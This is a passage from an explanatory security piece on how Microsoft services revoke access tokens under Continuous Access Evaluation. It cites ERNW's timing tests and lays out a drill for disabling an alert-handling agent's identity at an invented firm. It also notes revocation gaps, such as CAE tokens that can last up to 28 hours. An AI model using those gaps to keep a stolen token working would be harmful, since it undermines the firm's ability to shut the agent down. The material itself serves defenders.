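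In most of ERNW's tests, SharePoint and Teams rejected a token within 10 to 40 seconds of an event, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW measured each combination only three times, so these figures are rough.

In ERNW's tests, a policy that limits network locations worked best. Services with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) immediately rejected a token from a forbidden address in every measurement. An agent that manages alerts through Microsoft Graph could benefit from such a policy, because a stolen token would fail outside the allowed locations even before anyone noticed the theft. ERNW tested user accounts, but Microsoft also supports location policies for applications.

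CAE can also make a theft worse, because Microsoft lets some of these tokens last up to 28 hours. It expects to revoke them when something happens, but if the firm doesn't notice the theft, nothing triggers the revocation. Seven of the 33 services issued these long-lived tokens to ERNW. Microsoft also says that programs using CAE ignore a firm's own setting for token lifetime. For a user account, ERNW found that setting a sign-in frequency in Conditional Access brings the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes.

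Tests have given different results for what happens after an administrator deletes or disables an identity. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a case in which Graph kept accepting an application's token after the application's identity was deleted. In tests by Fabian Bader that ERNW summarises, deleting or disabling a user sometimes stopped even tokens without CAE from working. The first case involved an application rather than a user, and the products may have changed between the tests. The invented firm needs to test this with its own agent and API.

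### Rehearsing the shutdown

The invented firm should practise on an application that isn't in production. It could register a copy of the isolation identity and use it on two spare laptops:

1. An engineer gets a token, isolates the first laptop, and sends an isolation command to the second while it is switched off.
2. The person on call disables the identity and starts a stopwatch, using only the written instructions.
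3. The engineer repeats a command to the first laptop every ten seconds with the old token and notes when Defender rejects the token itself.
4. The person on call finds and cancels the pending isolation of the second laptop, then releases the first.
5. The engineer switches on the second laptop to confirm that it stays connected, and checks that the first two detection rules raised alerts that reached a person.

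The copy has the Machine.Isolate permission, so during the test it could probably isolate every device in the firm. The engineer should create the copy just before the test, keep its secret out of shared files, and delete the copy afterwards.

The third step gives the firm its most important measurement, which is how long Defender accepts the old token after the identity is disabled. If that is 70 minutes, the written instructions should tell analysts to keep checking for new isolations for at least 90 minutes after they disable the identity. Analysts should still release domain controllers immediately, but may have to release them again if the thief's token still works.

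The firm should repeat the exercise twice a year, including at least once at night. An analyst who has never disabled the agent may hesitate to do it at 3 a.m., especially if that also stops the triage of 2,000 alerts a day. The instructions should let the person on call disable the agent without asking a manager, and should name who will read the alerts until it is back.
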